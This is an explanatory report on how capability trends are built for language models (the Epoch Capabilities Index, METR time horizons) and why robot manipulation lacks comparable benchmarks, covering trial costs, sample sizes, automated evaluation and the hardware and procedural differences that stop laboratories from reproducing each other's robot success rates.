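# Why robotics lacks comparable benchmarks, and what that does to forecasts of robot progress

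## What does a capability trend need from a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems. Once they have scores for enough systems over enough years, they can plot capability against release date, and forecasters can extend the trend. Several such trends exist for language models (programs that read and write text, such as GPT-5 or Claude), and much of the argument about the speed of AI progress relies on them. Almost nothing comparable exists for robots that handle objects. Laboratories and companies publish many success rates and videos, but mostly from their own machines, in their own rooms, on tasks they chose themselves. Anyone predicting when robots will clear tables or pack boxes therefore has much less comparable data to work from.

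### From camera image to movement

A robot arm beside a kitchen sink has a two-finger gripper, one camera overhead and another on its wrist. A person has typed the instruction "put the mug in the sink". Several times a second, a program takes in the newest camera images, the angles of the arm's joints and the instruction. It outputs a few numbers that specify how far to shift the gripper in each direction, how far to turn it, and whether to open or close the fingers. A controller converts these numbers into motor commands, the arm moves about a centimetre, and the process repeats with new images. Nobody enters the mug's position, so the program has to infer it from the images. If the gripper brushes the handle and turns the mug, the next few movements have to change to account for it.

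The program is called the robot's policy, and it is now usually a neural network. Some policies do one job, such as this one with the mug. A generalist policy is meant for many tasks, and the instruction selects among them. A prominent kind of generalist policy is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. To build one, engineers take a model already trained on large amounts of images and text and train it further to output robot actions, hoping that what it learned about mugs and sinks from pictures will help the arm.

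A policy's embodiment is the physical robot it controls, including the arms, grippers, cameras and controller. A robot's score depends on both the policy and the embodiment. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an essay by a robotics researcher, lists hardware factors that often affect the outcome more than the algorithm does, including joint positions, sensor placement, motor types, play in the gears and heat build-up.

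A trial, which papers also call a rollout or an episode, is one attempt at the mug task from a set starting state. Before the next trial, somebody has to reset the scene by taking the mug out of the sink and putting it back on its mark. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the task by the stated criterion, so a robot that gets the mug into the sink in 15 of 20 trials scores 75%.

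Measuring a robot policy's success rate requires surroundings, physical or simulated, that change in response to the robot. One could instead record thousands of good demonstrations, feed the policy each image and check whether its output matches the recorded movement, much as one checks a language model's answers against a key. However, according to *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, small errors in movement accumulate and lead to different outcomes, and a good policy compensates for them and recovers. Recordings cannot show whether a policy would recover, because the recorded images do not change in response to its movements.

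### Four demands on a test

The simplest way to get a trend is to test successive systems on the same benchmark, as researchers did in image recognition. For years they mostly used a clean subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes of object. They tested two landmark network designs on it, ResNet in 2015 and ViT in 2020, and the two scores belong on one axis because the pictures and the scoring had stayed the same. In robotics, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's robot model Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 96% of the time at sorting parts on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz. To turn this figure into a point on a trend line, somebody would have to test older and newer policies on the same parts and equipment.

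A score also has to come from enough trials. A robot that succeeds in 15 of 20 trials could easily succeed in 13 or 17 of the next 20 without having changed, and a year of real progress may be no bigger than that difference.

A capability trend also needs a benchmark that is neither too hard nor too easy for the models being compared. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, and good and extremely good models both score 100%, so scores separate models only in the middle of the range. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Because language models improve quickly, they spend little time in the middle range of any one test.

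Fourth, equal differences in a benchmark's score must represent equal amounts of progress, because otherwise the slope of the trend line is meaningless. Percentage scores don't meet this requirement. Rises from 50% to 59% and from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the first eliminates about a fifth of the system's failures and the second eliminates nine in ten.

### Joining benchmarks: the Epoch Capabilities Index

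No single test of language models has met all four demands for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed to join many short-lived benchmarks into one long scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the version of their method that Epoch AI keeps up to date. Each model gets a single number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula that connects them, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, is

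expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how fast the score climbs around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: on WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%, while on ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, about 13 points are enough. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength sharply, and saturates sooner.

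One can turn the formula round and read capability off a score s:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

The fraction s / (1 − s) is the odds of success, so that a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

An invented example shows how this puts two models on one scale even though nobody ran them on the same test. Model A, an old model, has a score only on an easy benchmark, P, and Model B, a new one, has a score only on a hard benchmark, Q. A third model, M, has scores on both. Both slopes are 0.1, and M's capability is fixed at 130.

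1. M scores 80% on P. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing by 0.1 gives 13.9, so P lies 13.9 points below M, at 116.1.
2. M scores 20% on Q. The same arithmetic with the sign reversed puts Q at 143.9.
3. A scores 60% on P, which places it 4.1 points above P, at 120.2.
4. B scores 70% on Q, which places it 8.5 points above Q, at 152.3.

So B is about 32 points ahead of A. The scale also predicts that B would score about 97% on P and A about 9% on Q, though neither run took place.

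Without M, the comparison would be impossible. Adding 50 points to both B and Q would fit every remaining score equally well, because the formula contains only the difference between capability and difficulty. Since M is the only link, any error in its scores directly affects the result. If M had scored 30% on Q instead of 20%, Q's estimated difficulty would be lower, and B's estimated capability would drop by more than five points even though B had not changed.

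Epoch AI can link benchmarks through many shared models. Ho and colleagues fitted the first version of its scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but they overlap well because the team excluded any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The work was in collecting existing results, and the fit itself took seconds. The current version still requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range in which a score is informative. The scale's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

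The index handles saturation by adding harder benchmarks when models outgrow existing ones, and it has no maximum. But it needs some models to do reasonably well on each new test. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had scored much above the floor.

The scale is linear in that equal steps multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, ten more points multiply the odds by about 2.7, whether the model starts at 100 or at 140. The scale assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. This is not strictly true, since some models are better at code and others at images, but it is a fairly good approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for about 81% of the variation in the results.

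What the index lacks is a meaning for any value taken alone. "152" describes no task that a person could picture.

### Human time in the place of difficulty

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, avoids that drawback by using the time people take on a task as the measure of its difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check whether it was completed successfully. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI agent (a language model with tools and the freedom to take many steps) then attempts each task six times, independently.

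For each agent METR fits a curve of success against task length. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, with the letters changed to avoid a clash with the ones above, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, a is higher for more capable agents, and b is the rate at which the odds fall as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(a/b). This curve has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time replacing D and a/b replacing C.

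If b is 0.69, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours then has even odds on a two-hour task, 2 to 1 on a one-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is thirty minutes.

The "time" in "time horizon" is how long a task takes a person. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Tasks at an agent's horizon also don't all have a 50% success rate. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

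METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates but none at 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The missing figure matters for robotics because an 80% success rate is too low for household jobs such as carrying plates.

Trials are quick to run in this setting. METR says an evaluation of about 1,000 runs should in theory take a day, but in practice it takes a week or two because the software breaks and people have to check suspicious successes. A common test matters here too. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. Most of the change in the estimates came from the new set of tasks and from chance variation between runs.

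On METR's scale, each doubling of the time a task takes humans counts as an equal step, but that is open to dispute. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Where the two lines stand

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set an ECI record of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared.

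The latest firm reading of METR's measure is older, from January 2026. The longest 50% horizon in that month's table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It corrected an error in its calculations in March. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November. It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

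The two measures agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to METR's figure for models since 2023.

Neither construction depends on anything peculiar to language. A robotics laboratory could fit the same curves tomorrow if it had the scores to put into them. Those scores would have to come from tests with the following properties:

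- **A common test.** Many groups run their systems on the same tasks, under the same conditions, for years. Failing that, enough systems run on more than one test to link the tests together.
- **Enough trials.** Each score rests on so many attempts that chance cannot account for the difference between one year's systems and the next.
- **Headroom.** The best systems score well below the maximum, and the weaker ones score above zero.
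- **An even scale.** A step of a given size stands for the same amount of progress at the bottom of the scale and at the top.

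## What does it cost to test a robot, and how many trials does a claim need?

Each robot trial occupies a physical machine and usually a person beside it, whereas a language model can be tested on a thousand questions at once, unattended. Laboratories therefore run few robot trials, and many published success rates are too imprecise to show which of two policies is better.

### What goes into one trial

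A robot's attempt at a task can take less time than the rest of the test. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Toyota Research Institute, tested two-armed robots on eight jobs. The longest, coring and slicing an apple, took up to three minutes.

After each trial, somebody has to reset the scene. At Toyota, the operator viewed the live camera image overlaid on an image of the required starting scene, and moved the objects until the two matched. Scenes with many objects, cloth, food or liquid were hard to restore. A sliced apple can't be restored, so every trial needs a new apple. Operators sometimes misplaced an object, left one out or used a similar but wrong one.

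A person watches each trial and decides when to stop it. Toyota's operators ended a trial only when the robot had succeeded, become dangerous or stopped making progress. Under this rule, one policy turned a mug the right way up in 84% of its real trials, but it would have scored only 46% under the time limit in the team's simulator. Somebody also has to record the result. For the longer jobs, Toyota's operators filled in a checklist of yes/no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple and whether it had put the knife back in its sheath.

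Finally, repeated trials wear out the test objects. In about 2,500 trials for *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark run on cheap robot arms, a medicine carton and the velcro on a cable holder deteriorated. Replacing these objects costs little, but a worn object may make the task easier or harder for whichever policy is tested last.

Two papers report how long robot trials take. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, ran 2,331 trials of simple tabletop tasks, such as picking up a block, at roughly one minute each including the reset. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, report that a full comparison of OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, with rival policies took more than 2,500 trials and more than 100 hours of human labour, or about 2.4 minutes of labour per trial.

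If an operator costs $30 an hour, a 2.4-minute robot trial costs $1.20 in labor. If a language model costs $10 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), a 1,000-token answer costs one cent, and a computer can grade it against an answer key for almost nothing. At these rates, the robot trial costs about a hundred times as much, not counting the robot itself. The ratio is much smaller for language-model tasks such as METR's, on which an agent may work for hours and use far more tokens.

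But the price per item understates the difference, because language-model testers can run as many copies of a model at once as they can pay for, while a laboratory with one robot has to run its trials one after another. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a researcher who helped run a household-robot competition at Meta, reports that about 60 teams entered. The competition had a simulated stage and a real one in a purpose-built apartment, and the organisers briefly tested three of the entries on a real $25,000 robot.

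### From trials to claims

Suppose a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials. The observed rate is 80%, but the true rate, which the robot would show over an endless run of trials under the same conditions, may be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. For 16 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from 58% to 92%, so the result is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about one in twelve to about two in five.

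Halving the width of the plausible range for a robot's success rate takes about four times as many trials. With 40 successes in 50 trials, the range is 67% to 89%, and with 160 in 200, it is 74% to 85%.

Comparing two policies is harder because both scores are uncertain. Suppose one policy has a true success rate of 80% and another has 90%, so the second fails half as often. If each gets 20 trials, the worse policy will score at least as well as the better one about a quarter of the time.

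To plan a comparison, statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference between two equal policies. They also choose the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and 80% is a common choice. The number of trials per policy is then approximately

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. For rates of 80% and 90%, the bracket comes to 0.25 and the squared difference to 0.01, so each policy needs about 200 trials. With 50 trials each, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 30%.

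Claims of high reliability need the most trials. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about once in a thousand attempts, so if it carried 20 plates a day, it would drop one about every 50 days. To support a claim of 99.9% reliability, a tester needs enough successes in a row that a less reliable robot would have had less than a 5% chance of matching them. At a 99.9% success rate, the chance of n successes in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. If the robot fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 trials. By the same reasoning, a perfect score in 20 trials supports only the claim that the robot succeeds at least 86% of the time.

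The table converts several such claims into hours, using the two trial lengths above.

| Claim about one task | Trials in total | Hours at 1 minute each | Hours at 2.4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate near 80%, give or take 17 points | 20 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| One policy succeeds 80% of the time, another 50% | 72 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| One policy succeeds 90% of the time, another 80% | 400 | 6.7 | 16 |
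| At least 99% reliable | 300, no failures | 5 | 12 |
| At least 99.9% reliable | 3,000, no failures | 50 | 120 |

A laboratory could run the trials in any single row of the table, but each row covers only one task under one range of conditions. Comparing two generalist policies with success rates of 80% and 90% on each of 20 tasks would take 8,000 trials, or 320 hours at the longer trial length. The laboratory would have to repeat much of this work whenever it changed a policy.

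### A well-tested comparison

In the Toyota study, Barreiros and colleagues carefully tested whether a robot learns a task better if its policy has already trained on many others. They pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which covered more than 500 of their own tasks and included public data from other laboratories. They then fine-tuned copies of it, training each further on a single task. For comparison, they trained policies of the same design from scratch on each task.

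They ran about 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Each policy got 50 real trials or about 200 simulated ones per task and set of conditions. Fifty is towards the top of the 10 to 60 that Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, describe as feasible for one setting. The Toyota team's controls were more unusual:

- **Blinding.** The person running a trial did not know which policy was controlling the robot, and so could not favour one when setting out the objects or judging the result.
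- **Matched starts.** The team divided the trials into small bundles. Within a bundle, every policy faced the same starting scene, in random order, so that a change in the light during the afternoon would not consistently help one of them.
- **Checked scores.** Other staff reviewed about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases.
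- **Useful difficulty.** The team aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, where differences show most clearly, though some tasks turned out much easier or harder.

When the team pooled the results across tasks, the fine-tuned policies beat those trained from scratch, both on real robots and in simulation. Pretraining also cut the demonstrations needed for a new task by a factor of three to five. On one real-robot task, setting a breakfast tray, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations did better than a policy trained from scratch on all of them.

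Results for individual tasks were much less clear. The fine-tuned policy had a significantly higher success rate on only two of five long real-world tasks, none of which were in the pretraining data. With partial credit for each completed step, it was significantly better on four. In simulation, it was significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 after the team changed the lighting, camera settings and appearance of objects. Pretraining without fine-tuning brought no consistent advantage.

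The sample-size formula explains part of this pattern. With 50 trials per policy, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 50% to about 76%. Most smaller improvements are missed on a single task, and detecting them requires pooling results or giving partial credit. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because they could detect several of their own effects only with larger samples than usual and careful tests.

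Even this study did not measure the variation between training runs. Training is partly random, so a second run on the same data would produce a somewhat different policy. The team's intervals describe only the particular policies it tested, and testing several training runs of each kind would have multiplied the cost. After the trials, the team also found an error in how its code had scaled some of the pretraining data, but it did not repeat the trials because they cost so much. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the error had made little difference under normal conditions, and that the corrected policy did better under changed ones.

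### Stopping early

A fixed number of trials wastes effort when one policy is obviously better. Stopping as soon as the difference is significant would save trials, but it makes an ordinary statistical test invalid, because each look at the data is another chance of a fluke. If the experimenter looks five times at even intervals and applies a 5% test each time, the risk of declaring a difference between two equal policies rises to about 14%. Adding trials to a finished experiment that fell just short of significance causes the same problem.

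A sequential test lets experimenters check the results repeatedly while keeping the total risk of a false alarm fixed. Snyder and colleagues designed one, called STEP, for robots. The experimenter chooses a maximum number of trials and a total risk, usually 5%, and STEP spreads this risk evenly over the trials. Before testing starts, a computer works out whether to name a winner or continue for every combination of successes that the two policies might have at each stage. It makes the set of combinations that end the test as large as possible without exceeding the risk allowed up to that stage.

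On a towel-folding task, the team ran 50 trials each of an early and a late version of one policy. The early version succeeded in 56% of its trials and the late version in 92%. With STEP, the team would have identified the better version after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the chosen maximum, saving more than half the trials. In simulation, the team compared two versions of Octo, another generalist policy, on three tasks with up to 500 trials per version. STEP needed 36 trials on the first task, 131 on the second and 225 on the third, and nobody could have known those numbers beforehand.

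Policies with similar success rates still take many trials to tell apart. In 100 real trials of each policy on a task that involved putting a carrot on a plate, OpenVLA succeeded 76% of the time and Octo 68%. Those trials were not enough to show which policy was better using STEP. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if those were the true rates, an experimenter would have to allow for 500 trials per policy.

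Twenty trials each may be enough to show which of two policies is better, but the measured gap between them has a wide margin of error, and stopping early because the gap looks large tends to exaggerate it. This is a problem for plotting a trend, which requires the size of each improvement. STEP also accepts only success or failure, so it cannot use the partial credit that separated Toyota's policies on the long jobs.

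### Choosing which conditions to test

Testers need many trials to learn where even a single policy works on a single task. Liao and colleagues varied the object's position on the table, the table's height and a camera's position. They ran one trial of nearly every combination the arm could reach, on each of three tasks. This took more than 700 real trials per task and about 39 hours of work in all. They used the results as ground truth for judging methods that take less work.

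They then replayed the recorded results to see whether a tester could have learned the same from fewer, well-chosen trials. The method, active testing, starts with 30 random combinations. A statistical model uses these to predict the robot's score at every untested combination and how uncertain each prediction is. The tester runs the most informative combination next, updates the model and repeats. For example, if the robot has grasped a block at two neighbouring spots, a trial between them will probably add little, while one at an unexplored corner of the table may add a lot.

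Active testing typically needed 60 to 80 trials to match the accuracy of 100 random trials. This modest saving may be smaller in practice, because the replay assumed that every trial takes the same effort, while a method that jumps between combinations may require the operator to repeatedly move the camera and change the table height. The team also assumed that the robot would behave the same way each time under the same conditions, which its observations supported for the one policy it tested. It did not compare policies. Because the method deliberately oversamples some conditions, a tester can't simply average the results of the chosen trials to get a success rate and has to calculate the overall score from the model's predictions.

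### Taking the person out

Both methods reduce the number of trials, but somebody still has to attend each one. Zhou and colleagues built a system, AutoEval, in which software does most of the attendant's work. It has three main parts:

1. A model that interprets images looks at the scene after each trial and answers a question such as "Is the drawer open?" The team trained it for each task on about 1,000 example pictures, which took less than ten minutes to collect.
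2. A second robot policy undoes what the first one did, for instance by closing the drawer. It learns from about 100 demonstrations, which usually take less than two hours to record.
3. Safety checks confine the arm to its workspace and restart failed motors. Another image model checks the reset and orders a new attempt if necessary. If repeated attempts fail, the system calls a person.

One robot completed about 500 trials in 24 hours and needed human help three times. At this rate, the 400 trials needed to tell apart policies with 80% and 90% success rates would take about 19 hours, and the 3,000 needed to support a claim of 99.9% success would take six days, with hardly any human work. Zhou and colleagues report cutting supervision time by more than 99%, and their scores agreed closely with those from human-run tests.

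AutoEval works only for a narrow range of tasks. The robot must be able to undo what it did, which excludes slicing apples, and a camera must be able to see whether the trial succeeded. The team automated five tasks in three scenes, involving a toy sink, a drawer and a cloth, and each new task takes one to three hours of human effort to set up. AutoEval is therefore better suited to running many trials of one task than to covering the hundreds of tasks and places for which a generalist policy is meant. Reliability claims above 99% also require a very accurate automatic judge. If it wrongly marks one trial in a hundred as a failure, a perfect robot will appear 99% reliable.

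### Many cheap arms

*ArmnetBench v0.1* still uses a human operator, but has one operator look after several robots. Its test stations, or cells, use small, partly 3D-printed arms that cost about $150 each. With three cameras, a small computer and cardboard walls, a one-armed cell costs $359 and a two-armed cell $477. The benchmark ran on three cells, whose parts cost about $1,200 in total, not counting the workstation that ran the policies.

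The team trained seven policies on the same 50 demonstrations per task and gave each policy about 30 trials on each of 12 tasks, for a total of 2,518 trials. While one arm was working, the operator could reset another. The team estimated afterwards that resetting and scoring took about ten seconds of active work per trial, or about seven hours altogether. The operator also had to watch all three cells while the arms moved, so the total paid time must have been considerably longer.

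Over all 12 tasks, there were enough trials to separate the top two policies but not the next two. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 47.6% of its trials and the runner-up, π0, in 35.1%, a gap too large to be chance. The third and fourth policies, at 29.4% and 26.7%, could easily swap ranks if the test were repeated. Results on a single task are less precise, since a policy that succeeds in 15 of 30 trials has a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 67%.

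The cheap set-up also introduced errors that more trials would not remove. Operators varied object positions without recording them and had no fixed time limits for ending a trial. On one cell, a camera was misaligned for six of the seven policies, which may have lowered their scores relative to the seventh. Each task also ran on only one cell, so *ArmnetBench v0.1* does not show whether a policy would get the same score on another cell built from the same parts.

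## Why can laboratories not reproduce each other's robot results?

A robot's success rate depends on its policy and on the cameras, the table, the objects and the person who sets them out. A paper can describe only some of this, and parts of it are hard to copy even from a full description. A second laboratory that tests the same policy may therefore get a very different score.

### One cup and one coaster

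*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 30 tabletop tasks on robots that outside teams can control over the internet. In one task, an ARX-5, a fairly cheap robot arm with six joints, put a cup on a coaster in nine of ten trials. The policy controlling the arm was π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence.

To check the 90%, a second laboratory would have to match at least the following:

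- the arm, its gripper and its controller
- the position and angle of each camera, and the lighting
- the cup, the coaster and whatever else the cameras can see
- the starting positions, and the way a person restores them
- the rule for ending a trial and the criterion for success
- the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, and the checkpoint, which is the particular saved copy of the trained network

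With only ten trials, the 95% interval runs from 60% to 98%, so the second laboratory might score 70% by chance. A mismatch in any of these items can also change the true success rate, and more trials would not correct that.

### Cameras, arms and controllers

During training, a policy learns which movement goes with which image. If somebody remounts the camera, a cup that has not moved appears in a different part of the image, and the robot may reach for the wrong place. This effect is hard to isolate on a real robot because trials also differ in unintended ways.

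In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how changes to a robot's set-up affect a policy's results. They used LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, and changed one property of the set-up at a time while keeping the instructions, objects and success criteria the same. They tested eleven kinds of change at five levels of severity, with 500 trials per policy at each level on each group of tasks.

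Across the eight policies that went through the whole test, the success rate was 93% with no change, 91% at the mildest level of change, 77% at the middle level and 51% at the most severe. The table shows some of the middle-level results.

| Change to the robot's set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Main camera moved 20° around the workspace and up to 20% nearer or farther | 45% |
| Main camera turned 10° on its mount | 60% |
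| Robot's base moved 5 cm and turned 10° | 69% |
| Direction of every movement rotated by 10° (a calibration error) | 75% |
| Gripper pads 15% larger or smaller | 85% |
| Wrist camera turned 4° and moved 1 cm | 89% |
| Movement commands 20% too strong or too weak | 91% |

Objects leaving the picture did not cause most of the loss from moving the cameras. A needed object stayed out of view for the whole trial in only about 5% of the trials with a moved camera.

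Slowing the controller produced the worst result of any single change. The policies had learned to send 20 commands a second, and when the controller ran at five a second, they succeeded in 15% of trials. When the team replayed a sequence at the normal rate, the arm completed about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrived, so policies trained at that rate learn to request large movements. At the slower rate, the arm completed about 64% of each movement and overshot.

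Changing the hardware can also reverse a ranking. On the unchanged robot, the policies X-VLA and π0.5 succeed in 98% and 97% of trials. With the main camera turned by 10°, π0.5 still succeeds in 93% of trials, but X-VLA in only 20%. With the wrist camera turned by 8° and moved 2 cm, π0.5 drops to 37% and X-VLA to 70%. Two laboratories with different camera setups could therefore disagree about which policy is better even if both measured correctly.

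These drops may be larger or smaller on physical robots. Cui and colleagues used one simulated arm and made one change at a time, whereas two real laboratories differ in many ways at once. They also do not claim that their severity levels match the drift of real equipment. A second laboratory would normally fine-tune the policy on demonstrations from its own robot, which should recover some of the loss, but it would then be testing a different policy.

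Tests on real robots show the same kind of sensitivity, though it varies by task. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained with several camera positions succeeded in 5 of 30 trials of a headphone-stand task with the camera in a new position. A modified training method raised this to 14 of 30. On an easier task with a laptop lid, the policy trained with the modified method succeeded in all 30 trials.

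### Objects, light and the person resetting them

Yakefu and colleagues report that they have seen a measured success rate change from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same objects, task and policy. One cause was the person running the test. They compared three kinds of tester on two tasks:

- **Experienced testers** had recorded the training demonstrations and tried to set out the objects in the same way.
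- **New testers** had only read the task instructions. Their results were less stable, because they did not know how far the object positions were supposed to vary.
- **The policy's developers** got better scores than the others. They noticed where the robot tended to succeed and put the objects there more often, in a way that looked random.

The team now has testers match the live camera picture to a saved one, much as Toyota's operators did. This gave more stable results than relying on experienced testers. A second laboratory could use the method only if it had the saved pictures and a camera in the same place.

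Evidence is mixed on how much light and background affect a policy's success. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, policies succeeded in 90–100% of trials even when the light's intensity varied 500-fold. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) describes a real robot that helps a surgeon by following the suture. When its surroundings changed, π0's success rate fell from 75% to 50%, while two non-VLA policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, fell from 50% and 65% to 10%. An unreported difference between two rooms may therefore have little effect on one policy but greatly lower another's success rate.

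With a strict procedure, a single team can repeat its own results. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested three policies on 18 real tasks in three rounds, and the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. But an average over 18 tasks hides much of the variation in single tasks, and the same team ran every round, so the test doesn't show whether another laboratory would get the same results.

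### When does a trial count as a success?

Yakefu and colleagues stop a trial if the robot fails more than four retries in a row. A laboratory that allowed ten retries would probably report a higher score, and a laboratory that set a short time limit would probably report a lower score, as with Toyota's mug-turning policy.

The success criterion can matter as much. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) examined a simulated task in which a robot puts two mugs on two plates. A trial counts as a success if the centre of each mug is less than 30 mm from the centre of its plate. By this rule, π0.5 succeeded in 45 of 50 trials and another policy, VLA-Adapter, in all 50. In all five failures, both mugs were resting on their plates and had missed the limit by less than 4 mm. If those trials counted as successes, both policies would score 100%.

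The same task also produced doubtful successes. The benchmark ends a trial as soon as the mugs are in position, and OpenVLA-OFT reached that point 47 times. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit let the policy run for one more second, the mugs stayed in position the whole time in only 16 of those trials. In one of the others, the gripper was still holding the mug and lifted it again. Requiring the mugs to stay in position could therefore have made the score much lower.

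Benchmarks also differ on whether the arm must return to its starting position. Yakefu and colleagues give points for returning it after opening a drawer, but do not require it for success. *RoboDojo* requires it for stacking bowls, and π0.5 failed one trial in which it stacked the bowls properly but did not return its arms.

Sometimes the success criterion doesn't match the instruction. *Faster and Better?* (2026) lists 22 bugs in seven simulated benchmarks. In one shoe-placing task, the program that judged success also checked which way the toe pointed, although the instruction didn't mention direction. Anyone can read and correct that program in a simulator, but on a real robot a person often judges success, so a second laboratory needs the rule in writing.

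### Which policy was it?

The name "π0.5" does not identify a policy precisely enough to repeat a test. Yakefu and colleagues got their nine successes out of ten with a copy of π0.5 that they fine-tuned on the cup task alone, for which they provide up to 1,000 demonstrations. A volunteer fine-tuned another copy on about 50 demonstrations from each of many tasks, and that copy succeeded in seven of ten trials. The difference on this task could be chance, but over all 30 tasks the success rate was about 43% with single-task fine-tuning and 18% with multi-task fine-tuning.

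Results also depend on which checkpoint a laboratory tests. Checkpoints are the many copies of a network that engineers save during training, and they can perform very differently, as the two versions of the towel-folding policy did. Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score and then publishing that same score exaggerates the result. If five checkpoints each have a true success rate of 60% and each gets 20 trials, the best of the five will score about 73% on average. A second laboratory that retests that checkpoint should expect 60%.

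Even with the right checkpoint, a small software setting can greatly lower a policy's score. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce published scores in simulation, where the room and the objects are identical for everyone. When they gave X-VLA the wrong source of data about the arm's position, its success rate on LIBERO fell from 97.8% to 42%. Some policies output the position the gripper should reach and others output how far it should move, and mistaking one for the other gave a success rate of zero. OpenVLA needs its images cropped in a way that its paper does not mention, and omitting the crop lowered its score by about three points.

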